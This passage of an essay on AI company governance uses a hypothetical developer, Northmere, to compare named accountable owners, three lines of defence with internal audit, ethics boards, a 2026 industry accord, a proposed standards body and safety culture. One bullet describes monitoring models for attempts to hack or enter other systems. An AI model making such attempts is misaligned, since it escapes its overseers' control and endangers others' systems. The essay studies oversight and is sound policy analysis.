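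The proposals also suggest that a firm can name too many people. The FCA wants to abolish "Other Overall Responsibility", Abarca's category of senior manager, because firms have used it as a catch-all and appointed more senior managers than they need. If Northmere named forty owners, it would largely recreate the problem of many hands. However, some respondents warned the Treasury that cutting too many senior posts could leave gaps or overburden the people who remain.

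### Airlines and company accounts

US aviation rules deal more directly with the owner's power. Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations requires an airline to identify an "accountable executive" who has final authority over its operations, controls the money and staff they need, and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety performance. A safety director who has to ask someone else for a budget wouldn't qualify. At Northmere the accountable executive would almost certainly be the chief executive, who has the power but not the time or the expertise that Weber wanted. The aviation rules partly make up for this by having the accountable executive appoint managers to run the safety system day to day.

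The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to sign a certification in each annual and quarterly report. They must certify that they have reviewed the report, know of no materially false statement in it, and have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

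Northmere could borrow this too. Before a release, the chief executive would sign a statement that the tests ran as the safety framework requires and that he knows of no unresolved finding that the safeguards are too weak. He couldn't honestly sign while the advisory group's objection stood, and he would find it much harder to say later that nobody told him. But accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, and an outside auditor checks the result. Nobody has an equally settled rule for what to conclude about a model when two attacks out of ten succeed, so an executive could sign in good faith and be badly wrong.

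### The idea in European AI rules

Some of this has reached AI companies through the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and assurance. A company that signs up agrees to define, assign and document these responsibilities at every level of the organisation. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it must also keep records of its main decisions about risk, and the reasons for them, for at least ten years and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. These records could serve a similar purpose to the British statements of responsibilities by letting an official investigating a failure see who had the task and what that person knew.

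The code is much weaker than the British regime in other ways. No regulator approves the head of research as fit to own the risk, and any fines under the AI Act for breaching these duties fall on the company. The code ties the decision to release a model to whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but a company could name its head of product as the owner of that risk and still leave the decision with the chief executive.

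### When the post goes wrong

Northmere could appoint a respected researcher as chief safety officer, name her as the owner of every safeguard and keep the launch date unchanged. She would then answer for a result she couldn't change. Supporters of a named owner mostly agree with this criticism, and reply that the post must come with authority, resources and direct access to the board. American rules required much the same for the staff who ran contractors' diversity plans.

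In practice, authority would mean that the release could not go ahead without her signature. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a version of this authority, because the officer shares the final decision with the chief executive. Resources would include her own budget and enough computing power to repeat a test when she doubts the result. Direct access would let her take a dispute to the board's safety committee before the launch, without asking the chief executive first. If she lacked any of the three, Northmere would probably do better to name the chief executive and admit that he decides.

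The owner may also become a scapegoat. A critic could say that Abarca was punished for a collective mistake, since moving a whole bank to a new platform is hardly one person's project. The TSB case is less unfair than that suggests, because the PRA's finding concerned his own supervision of the outsourcing and the regulators also fined the bank. The bank's fine was £48.65 million, according to Mishcon de Reya, roughly 600 times his. The reasonable-steps test protects an owner who did the job properly and was unlucky, but it offers little protection inside a company, where a chief executive can dismiss the safety officer after an incident, announce that the problem is solved and change nothing else. A written record of what the officer asked for, and who refused it, would make this harder if the board has a copy.

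Fear of blame can also make the post hard to fill. Several firms told the Treasury that the British regime's individual accountability puts off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. A bank may be better off without some of them, but very few people understand frontier models well enough to take responsibility for their risks. An AI company that scared off half of those people might end up appointing someone who would approve anything.

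Even a powerful owner may side with the executives who appoint them, set their pay and can usually dismiss them. British regulators can partly counter this by rejecting a candidate, but the October proposals would reduce that power. Many firms would only have to notify the regulator of appointments to some posts. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) lists among these posts the head of internal audit and the chairs of the board's risk and audit committees, who are supposed to challenge the executives. A minority of respondents to the Treasury had warned that firms might make unsuitable appointments under internal pressure, for example from a parent company's headquarters. AI developers don't face even this much outside scrutiny when they choose a safety officer. The nearest substitute would be for independent directors to appoint the officer, set the pay and approve any dismissal.

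Giving one person more power also makes that person's mistakes more serious. Hunter, the former bank chief executive, at various times held some or all of the duties of chief executive, head of risk and head of finance, according to A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps*. This made it very clear who was responsible, but a person in that position is partly checking his own work. Colleagues may also stop looking for problems once they know safety is officially someone else's job. The PRA thinks individual and collective accountability can complement each other if firms approach them correctly. But Bvalco's *Note on collective and individual accountability* says the regulator's own evaluation recommended seeking further views on whether they reinforce each other. At Northmere, an owner with a veto who reads two out of ten as harmless would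 release the model, and everyone else might assume the expert had it under control.

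## The case for dividing responsibility and checking it

Northmere's head of product and chief executive both gain from an early launch, so people who favour dividing responsibility think neither should be the only judge of whether the model is safe. They would split the work into parts and have each part checked by someone who gains nothing from the release.

Even an honest executive who has promised customers a launch date will find it easier to see two successful attacks out of ten as reassuring. Engineers can make the same mistake. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the governance researcher Schuett (2023) points out that the people who test a model are often the ones who built it, and may play down a worrying result without realising it.

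### Three lines for one release

The three lines model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when regulators began to recommend it to banks. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The paper also describes how an AI company could adopt the model.

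The first line consists of the people who build and sell the model. At Northmere, the research and product teams would list the ways criminals could misuse the model, run the tests, build the monitor and tell the board what they found. Responsibility runs from the researcher in charge of the project to the executive in charge of research or product. Schuett advises against dividing the executive's responsibility among several people, because each would feel less responsible. This line should catch ordinary failures, such as a test that nobody ran or a safeguard that doesn't work.

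The second line helps and challenges the first. It usually includes the risk, legal and compliance staff, under a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. Northmere's risk officer might ask why the testers examined the model without the tool the product team plans to attach, or why two out of ten counts as a low score. The second line should catch wishful thinking in the first, as well as dangers that no single team is responsible for.

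Internal audit is the third line. It reports directly to the board of directors, normally through the audit committee, and takes no part in building the model or managing its risks. As Schuett explains, the chief risk officer tells directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that report. Directors need this check because most work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they are supposed to oversee. If Northmere's risk officer had approved every test report without reading it, the first two lines' records would show no problem, and it would be internal audit's job to notice.

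### What an internal auditor would examine

An internal auditor at an AI company could start by reviewing the company's choice of tests, since a company can't find a dangerous ability it never looks for. She could also sit in on meetings and interview staff to learn whether they take the safety framework seriously. Schuett thinks this matters most for promises to pause. A pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. An engineer whose manager has threatened to fire her for raising a problem could also go to internal audit. She might trust it more than other departments because it doesn't answer to management, and she wouldn't have to take secrets outside the company.

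*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of audit. At Northmere, a model-level audit might repeat the attacks on the ten practice targets. A system-level audit would check whether the monitor raises an alarm and whether anyone responds. A governance-level audit would check whether the advisory group's objection reached the directors before the launch.

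Gomez and colleagues consider model-level audits the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, because people keep finding new ways to misuse a model. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay current longest. Yet at the end of 2025 they saw little evidence that anyone was checking governance at frontier developers, while outside organisations such as METR were already testing models. So companies seemed to be neglecting the easiest kind of audit. Relying on governance audits alone would be a mistake, though, because Northmere could follow its procedures perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

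Northmere would also have to choose between using its own staff and hiring an outside firm. Its own staff would know the company well but might be reluctant to embarrass their colleagues. An outside firm would be more independent but would need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in employing a head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists. Either way, good candidates are scarce. Schuett found few people who understood both auditing and frontier AI, and he expects companies to have to train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing.

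As of 2024, Schuett saw no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function of this kind. He had noted in an earlier paper that big technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet had internal auditors, but that they often neglected AI's risks to society. The EU's code of practice has since given companies more reason to change this, because those that sign it have to assign the assurance role to someone.

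### Whether more checkers make anyone more careful

A common criticism of the three lines is that sharing responsibility among several people leaves nobody really responsible. Northmere's testers might take less care because the risk officer will review their work. The risk officer might approve it with little scrutiny because internal audit comes next, and the auditors might assume that the testers know their own field. Together, the three checks could easily be less effective than a single careful one.

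Supporters reply that each line has its own job. The first line remains responsible for the risk, so the head of product can't use the risk officer's approval as an excuse. I think this is right in principle, but it works only if the board would actually blame the head of product for a mistake the risk officer also missed.

The second line may also be too weak to challenge the first. Schuett describes Arndorfer and Minto's research on banks, which found that second-line staff were often too close to the people making profits and lacked the skills to question them. The problem could be worse at an AI company, where the people who best understand a new model are usually the ones who built it. Risk staff may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

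The directors could receive too many reports. If the risk officer, the internal auditors and two outside evaluators all write separately and define "high risk" differently, a director might read every report and not notice that nobody tested the new tool. Schuett suggests that the checkers agree on their terms and combine their reports where they can.

There is very little evidence on whether the three lines model makes companies safer, and Schuett found no good study of it. The closest he cites is a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, which compared parts of the same company that had and hadn't been audited. Managers of the audited parts perceived a larger fall in risk, but an audit may well make managers feel safer even if it doesn't reduce risk. Schuett also considers the scandals and crises that the model failed to prevent only weak evidence against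 it, because the companies involved may have applied it badly.

### An ethics board of outsiders

Northmere could also ask people with no career in the company to review the release. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the choices a company would face in setting up such a board. It defines an ethics board as a group, separate from the board of directors, that exists to promote ethical behaviour in the company.

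Its independence depends heavily on its legal form. If Northmere chose six employees, they would know whom to ask about the tests and might hear about problems informally. But the chief executive could disband the group, and its members would risk their jobs by opposing him. The alternative is a separate organisation with a contract, like Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays several years' money in advance into a trust, which funds a company that contracts with the board's members. Meta therefore can't easily cut off their pay after a decision it dislikes.

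Only a separate organisation can easily make binding decisions, because the company can agree by contract to follow them. Even then, Northmere could still release the model in breach of contract. It might have to pay a penalty, which it could treat as a cost of launching on time. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, Meta's board was the only one they knew of whose decisions were binding, and it ruled on content, not the release of AI models. They expect many companies to refuse to give up so much control.

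An ethics board that only advises can still publish its objections, or its members can resign. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Resigning made their objection very public, but it also effectively ended the board, so members can carry out this threat only once.

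The board could do much more than advise on a single release. Members might review the company's risk management, commission their own tests from outside experts or serve as a contact for whistleblowers. In the strongest version they could veto a launch, while in a weaker one they could only delay it until they had seen a test result.

The choice of members can also end the project. Google announced an AI council in 2019 and shut it down a week later, after a backlash against some of the people it had appointed. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee should often choose the first members, that the board should pick their successors, and that nobody should be able to remove a member over a decision. They expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal knowledge. Full-time members would understand the company better, but qualified people usually have other jobs.

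Even procedural rules about meetings would matter a lot at Northmere, which has three weeks until its launch. Meta's Oversight Board normally gives its members eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting, but can hold a remote one with two days' notice. A board that could meet only in person, or only when the company asked, might not meet until after the release.

Outsiders also depend heavily on what managers show them. A company can withhold a bad result, send it late or bury it in a long document. Schuett and colleagues recommend comparing several sources and expect internal audit and outside assessors to be the most objective. Dependence on managers makes an ethics board a poor substitute for the three lines, though it could be a useful addition. But if Northmere's staff relied on the board to find problems, they might assess the risks less thoroughly themselves.

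### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a similar division of work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that they signed it with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". The accord is one page long, voluntary and unenforceable as a contract with the government. It has four layers:

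- The company monitors its models during training and use, both for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack or enter other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they reveal.

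The internal team doesn't fit neatly into the three lines. It reports to the board committee, as internal audit would. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as also fixing the problems it finds, which is closer to the work of the first two lines. At Northmere, a team that repaired the monitor and then told the directors that the monitor worked would be checking its own work, so the external auditor would have to provide the independent check.

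According to National Law Review, the accord sets no qualifications, independence test or testing method for that auditor, and does not require the company to publish the results. Northmere could therefore announce that an independent firm had examined its safeguards without disclosing that the firm had found no working monitor. The accord also doesn't specify what the board committee must do about a serious finding. OpenAI's Foundation already has a committee that can halt a release, but another company could satisfy the accord with a committee that only asks for a progress report.

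The accord has no penalties, and no agency supervises it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees some advantages in this, because companies can change their methods as the technology changes and choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. The institute also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, might be able to punish a company that breaks its public promise. That would give the accord some force, but also give companies another reason to promise as little as possible.

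The Cato Institute objects that nobody has settled what counts as "robust" controls or what sanctions the government could use, which leaves officials wide discretion over how they treat companies. It also objects that a new developer that hasn't signed the accord may have no duties. The accord does raise the possibility of turning its steps into law later. The administration has also set up a Super Intelligence Force. Crowell & Moring expects the force to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October.

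### Auditors who need the next contract

Suppose Northmere asks two firms to audit its safeguards. One wants eight weeks and full access to the model, while the other would read the policy documents and finish by Friday. The accord has no standard that would rule out the second firm, and Northmere has a launch in three weeks. Even the more careful firm would know that it could lose next year's contract if it wrote a harsh report.

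Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the gap in the accord a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. A commentary by another auditor, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that rules would protect firms that audit properly from cheaper ones that don't. Both writers have a commercial interest, because strict rules could bring established firms more customers. But the worry doesn't depend on their motives, since any company with a launch date would be tempted by a quick audit.

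As with a safety officer, Northmere could reduce the problem by having independent directors appoint the auditor and set the auditor's pay. Publishing the findings would help too, because an auditor who missed something obvious would lose the trust of other clients.

California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, which would make it easier to find out who is auditing. How much a registry improves audits depends on what a firm must prove to be listed and what could get it removed. Illinois's SB 315 concerns annual audits, which could work well for governance because it changes slowly. But Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. Three or four models could come out between audits, so a company would still need someone to check each release.

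### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees what the company has prepared for the visit. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in a post on 12 September to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. He said Anthropic would do this whatever its competitors did. OpenAI has also pledged to embed outside evaluators, and its November agreement gives four of them access to its internal models and systems.

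Embedded evaluators most directly address the worry that checkers see only what managers show them. At Northmere, such an evaluator could read the testers' discussions, discover that nobody had tried the new tool and ask the product team about it the same day. But she would have no right to make the final decision. If the chief executive went ahead anyway, the evaluator could only object, and how much her objection mattered would depend on whether she could speak to the directors or the public.

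After a year of working beside her colleagues, she might also start to see things as they do. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and evaluators who sit in the same offices could face the same pressure. Rotating them would help, although each replacement would need time to learn how the company works. Permanent access also gives more people a chance to leak or steal a model. Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting this risk with measures such as different levels of access for different auditors, secure rooms and access that expires.

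### A standards body run by the industry

Someone still has to decide what counts as a competent evaluator. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are modelling it on FINRA, the organisation through which the US securities industry regulates its brokers. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. By late September they planned to go ahead without it and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

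The provisionally named Standards Authority for Frontier AI would fill several of the accord's gaps. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, it would accredit auditors, support outside tests before a release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and work out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice. The planners had not agreed on whether it should test models itself. A US government centre already does this, but some of the planners think it has too few resources.

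Membership was also unsettled, and the planners didn't expect the first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. Some people in the industry also fear that the largest companies would write rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

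A body like this could stop Northmere from hiring the firm that promises to finish by Friday. But the companies that need the audits would also create the organisation that approves the auditors, so the original problem could recur there. In September, the list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, though the planners had not yet approached everyone on it. If Christiano took the post and stayed on the OpenAI Foundation's board, he would be advising the body that decides who is fit to audit OpenAI.

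## The case for training and a shared safety culture

An accredited auditor or a safety officer with a veto would still depend heavily on what Northmere's staff had noticed. Suppose a junior engineer on the product team realises that the testers never tried the model with the tool her team is about to attach. Nobody senior knows this yet, and they will find out in time only if she understands why the tool matters, thinks reporting the gap is part of her job and isn't afraid to delay the launch.

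People who put training and culture first think many safety problems start when employees don't pass on what they know. Officers, committees and auditors mostly see what someone further down chose to report. On this view, a company with one weak committee and engineers who speak frankly could easily be safer than one with four good committees and engineers who are afraid to.

### What a safety culture is

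The term "safety culture" spread after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, when advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it to help explain the accident. They later defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of an organisation and its people that make safety an overriding priority and ensure that each safety issue gets the attention it deserves.

This definition covers the organisation as well as individuals, so a course can supply only part of a safety culture. Northmere could teach every engineer how attackers misuse models, but if it then promotes only the people who ship on time, the engineers will probably learn more from the promotions than from the course. They still need the training, because an engineer who cares a lot about safety but has never seen an attack might not realise that the new tool makes one easier.

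Kalev and colleagues would object that when everyone shares a goal, it tends to be nobody's main job. Supporters of a shared culture can accept this and appoint a safety officer. They also want other employees to report problems that fall between two people's jobs, because the officer is unlikely to find these alone.

### Organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that run dangerous operations with surprisingly few serious accidents. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. Their examples included air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover land jets on a moving deck.

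A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but the researchers found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first. In the terms used for Northmere, the navy gives almost everybody a decision right, but only to stop operations.

The organisational psychologists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits they thought such organisations share. Staff treat small failures as signs of larger ones and distrust simple explanations. Managers pay close attention to the work itself, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person who knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. At Northmere, people with these habits would want to know why two attacks succeeded before they were reassured by the eight that failed.

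Weick and Sutcliffe also describe a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched. The next day, his superiors commended him at a ceremony. Northmere's equivalent would be to publicly thank an engineer who admits, two days before the launch, that she forgot to run a test.

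This research describes good habits well but offers weaker evidence that they prevent accidents. The researchers mostly chose organisations that already had good records, so they couldn't tell how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. The findings may also not apply as well to AI, because an aircraft carrier's crew repeats much the same operation thousands of times, while a frontier developer may release a substantially different model every few months. A developer that pauses work for safety may also lose customers to competitors, which isn't a risk for a navy that pauses flights.

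### The Baker panel and BP's refineries

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review. BP funded the review, and former US Secretary of State James Baker chaired it. The eleven members of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, studied all five of BP's American refineries through visits, interviews, technical reviews, documents and a workforce survey.

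BP already had many of the formal measures that the previous two views recommend. It had internal standards for dangerous processes, programmes to analyse hazards, regular audits and several ways of sharing lessons from accidents. From 1999 to 2005, managers sent annual reports on health, safety and the environment to a committee of the board. BP's stated goal was "no accidents, no harm to people".

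Before the explosion, BP mainly judged the safety of its refineries by injury rates, which largely reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents. When these rates improved, BP mistakenly took this as a sign that it also had the risk of fires and explosions under control. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it measured how often its chatbot refuses rude requests and concluded that criminals couldn't use the model to break into a hospital's computer systems.

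The Baker panel thought BP's system probably led staff to under-report incidents and near misses. It found that BP had not established trust and open communication between managers and workers at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting. BP also combined the figures from different refineries before they reached senior managers, so more information was lost. Executives either didn't receive the warning signs about particular refineries or didn't respond to them effectively. Auditors had repeatedly found some of the same faults, which suggests BP was not fixing their causes.

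Two of the panel's ten recommendations directly support the culture view. It wanted BP to build a trusting and open culture at each refinery, and to make sure that everyone from executives to contractors knew enough about dangerous processes. But it criticised BP for relying too heavily on computer-based training at most of the refineries, and wanted more rigorous teaching.

Supporters of a named owner can also cite the report. BP had many staff working on process safety, but its refining business had no designated senior leader for it. Nor had BP shown that it held executives and managers accountable for process safety. The panel therefore recommended clearer accountability, better audits and an independent monitor who would report to the board for at least five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board similarly called for both better incident reporting and a new director with expertise in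 process safety.

The panel's terms also excluded finding the cause of the explosion or assigning blame. Its report is good evidence that committees and audits can miss what workers know, but it can't show that the fifteen deaths would have been prevented if workers had spoken more frankly.

### Making it safe to object

The Northmere engineer would normally take her worry to her manager first, but he may be the person who promised to attach the tool by Friday. In that case she needs another channel, ideally one that lets her stay anonymous and still answer questions. An anonymous note reading only "the tests are incomplete" would be hard to investigate if no one could ask her which tests she meant.

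She also needs protection from retaliation. Northmere might keep her on but leave her off the next interesting project, so somebody should check how managers treat her for a year or so after the investigation. The company should protect her even if she turns out to be wrong about the tool, as long as she had reasonable grounds. Otherwise people will wait until they are certain before they report a concern, which could easily be after the launch.

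A complaint about the chief executive needs to reach the board through a channel the chief executive doesn't control. Some laws protect staff who go to the authorities, but advocates of a strong safety culture hope to resolve such complaints long before anyone needs to do that.

### Whistleblowing policies at AI companies

The Future of Life Institute found that only two of the nine companies in its July 2026 index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta described theirs in a survey, so the Institute's reviewers can judge them, but prospective employees would find that harder. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but the Institute found no public copy of the policy.

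The Institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on a long list of items, mostly from international standards. It gave no points where it had no information, so a low score can reflect secrecy or a bad policy.

| Part of the policy | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| How the company investigates | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
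| How it checks that the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Concerns specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

None of the other five companies scored above 1.0.

These four companies are better at inviting reports than at showing what happens to them. All four received full marks for protecting people who report a breach of the company's safety framework, but only OpenAI received full marks for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days and to tell the person within three months what it is doing about the report. None of the nine companies earned a point for watching for retaliation after an investigation ends or for measuring whether its reporting system works, so an engineer at any of them would have little evidence that the system is effective.

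The four companies also have different gaps. Anthropic was the only one of the four to get credit for anonymous two-way contact, but it got none for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. Its July safety policy does, however, send complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one director. Meta was the only company to get any points for training staff and investigators to use the system, and it got full marks. It was also the only one of the four to get no points for stating that confidentiality agreements can't stop someone from raising a safety concern.

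That omission matters because Meta has enforced such an agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Meta, published a memoir about the company. An emergency arbitration ruling then barred her from promoting it or disparaging Meta, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that this and other cases undermined a reasonable policy. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match those companies' policies.

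Some of these cases are hard to interpret. OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, but the company gave sexual discrimination as the reason. A former Google DeepMind engineer claims Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel, and Google disputes his account. Few of the cases concern a dangerous model, so they are only indirect evidence of how a company would treat the Northmere engineer, though her colleagues would probably still draw conclusions from them.

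The index lists no recent public cases of retaliation at Anthropic, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Anthropic gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024. Having no listed cases could mean that a company treats critics well, or that its critics have kept quiet.

### The European rule on AI literacy

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act makes some training compulsory. It concerns "AI literacy", defined as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The article applies both to companies that provide AI systems and to those that use them at work, so it covers the bank that uses AI to sort loan applications as well as Northmere, if Northmere sells in Europe.

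The EU relaxed this duty in 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the old and new wording. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a "sufficient level" of literacy. Now they must take measures "to support the development" of literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They still have to consider what their staff already know, where the system will be used and whom it will affect.

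The new version took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the EU's member governments had wanted a purely voluntary rule, while the European Parliament had wanted a more prescriptive one. The compromise requires companies to make an effort but does not require them to achieve a particular outcome.

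Companies can meet the duty in different ways. In October 2025, while the stricter wording was in force, the Dutch data protection authority published a four-step plan: identify, set objectives, implement and evaluate (SAIG, 2026). To follow it, the bank could list its AI systems and the people who use them, decide what each group needs to know, teach it, and then check whether loan officers can spot a bad recommendation. It could more cheaply buy an online course and keep the attendance list. Giving everyone the same course would be harder to defend, because the law requires companies to take people's knowledge and work into account. The European Commission must also publish practical examples, which many companies will probably copy.

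Even the careful version of the course only gives staff knowledge. Article 4 doesn't require the bank to listen to a loan officer who reports that the model treats identical applicants differently. Researchers have run experiments on a separate problem, which is how long people remember such a course.

### Whether a company can order a culture

Critics say that a safety culture is hard to create by instruction and easy to claim. Northmere's chief executive could announce that safety comes first, and nobody could prove him wrong until he had to choose between safety and a launch date. Official rules don't help much. The EU's code of practice lists reminding workers of the whistleblowing policy every year as one example of a healthy risk culture, which a company could do with a single email. The Future of Life Institute admits that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety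 culture.

Supporters reply that a company can at least ask its staff. The Institute's own benchmark is that at least 70% of staff agree, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The Baker panel showed that this kind of inquiry can reveal real differences. It found a very open and trusting environment at BP's Cherry Point refinery but not at its Toledo refinery. An outsider who read only BP's corporate policies would have had no reason to expect this. But the panel also found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries, including Cherry Point, so trust wasn't enough.

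An average can also hide the answers of the people who matter most. If Northmere had 300 employees and all twelve of its testers were afraid to speak up, 96% of the staff could still say they felt safe doing so. The company would need to look at the testers' answers separately, but in a group of twelve, people may doubt that their answers are anonymous.

The other reply is that leaders shape a culture through what they measure and reward. BP emphasised personal safety for years and improved it significantly, but it neglected the risk of explosions and performed badly there. Its leaders could evidently change how people behaved when they paid attention to a risk. Northmere's chief executive could do something similar by promoting a manager who had delayed a release for a good reason. This would be more convincing than a speech because he would have to give something up.

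However, this makes the culture depend heavily on the chief executive, who also has the strongest reason to launch. Northmere's head of testing did speak up, and the advisory group backed her. A frank and well-trained workforce can make sure he knows about a danger before he decides, but it can't make him wait two months for the monitor.

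## The case that internal arrangements are for show without outside pressure

Northmere's chief executive can overrule employees who speak frankly because he risks very little by doing so. Launching on time wins the company customers, and if his testers turn out to be right, most of the damage falls on the victims of criminals who use the model. Sceptics expect a company to keep its safety officer, auditors and courses while they cause little trouble, and to work around them once they threaten a launch. They think a company changes its behaviour only when somebody outside can inspect it, fine it or take it to court.

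### How an office can exist for appearance

Much of the theory behind this view comes from two Stanford sociologists, Meyer and Rowan (1977). In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they tried to explain why organisations have so many official departments and procedures that bear little relation to their daily work. They argued that some structures spread because lawmakers, professions and the public regard them as the proper way to run an organisation, whether or not they work. Adopting them makes it easier for an organisation to attract money and support and to defend itself against a charge of negligence. Northmere might appoint a safety officer mainly because serious AI companies have one, and because it can then name someone when an investor or minister asks who is responsible for safety.

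This matters most when outsiders can't judge the product. It is hard to tell whether a school taught well, for example, so people check whether its teachers have certificates. Similarly, hardly anyone outside Northmere can tell whether its frontier model is safe, but anyone can see whether the company has a committee.

But an officer who took the job literally would delay launches. Meyer and Rowan think organisations handle this kind of conflict by decoupling policy from practice. Managers hand the work to professionals whom nobody inspects, keep the goals vague and avoid collecting figures that would reveal a failure. In their example, hospitals count the patients they treat and try to ignore cure rates. Northmere could likewise report how many tests it ran and never measure how many attacks its monitor missed. This can work without anyone lying, because colleagues assume that the safety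 officer is doing her job. Outsiders often accept the arrangement too, because a real inspection would imply that they don't trust the company.

Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. They noted that staff who believe in the official goal often work informally to make things turn out well. Their theory explains how an office that exists only for show could survive for years, but an investigator would still have to find out whether Northmere's office is like that.

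### Why courts may accept the office as proof

A court could expose an office that existed only for show by asking what it had done, but the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that American judges often failed to ask. Civil rights law banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do about it, so employers created equal opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures. Judges gradually came to see these as signs of fair treatment. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and her colleagues examined 1,024 federal opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more willing over time to defer to such structures without checking whether they worked.

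In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer facing a claim of harassment by a supervisor can sometimes escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. The rule is sensible if the procedure works, but it also protects an employer whose staff avoid the procedure because they expect nothing to come of it, unless they can convince a judge that this expectation was reasonable.

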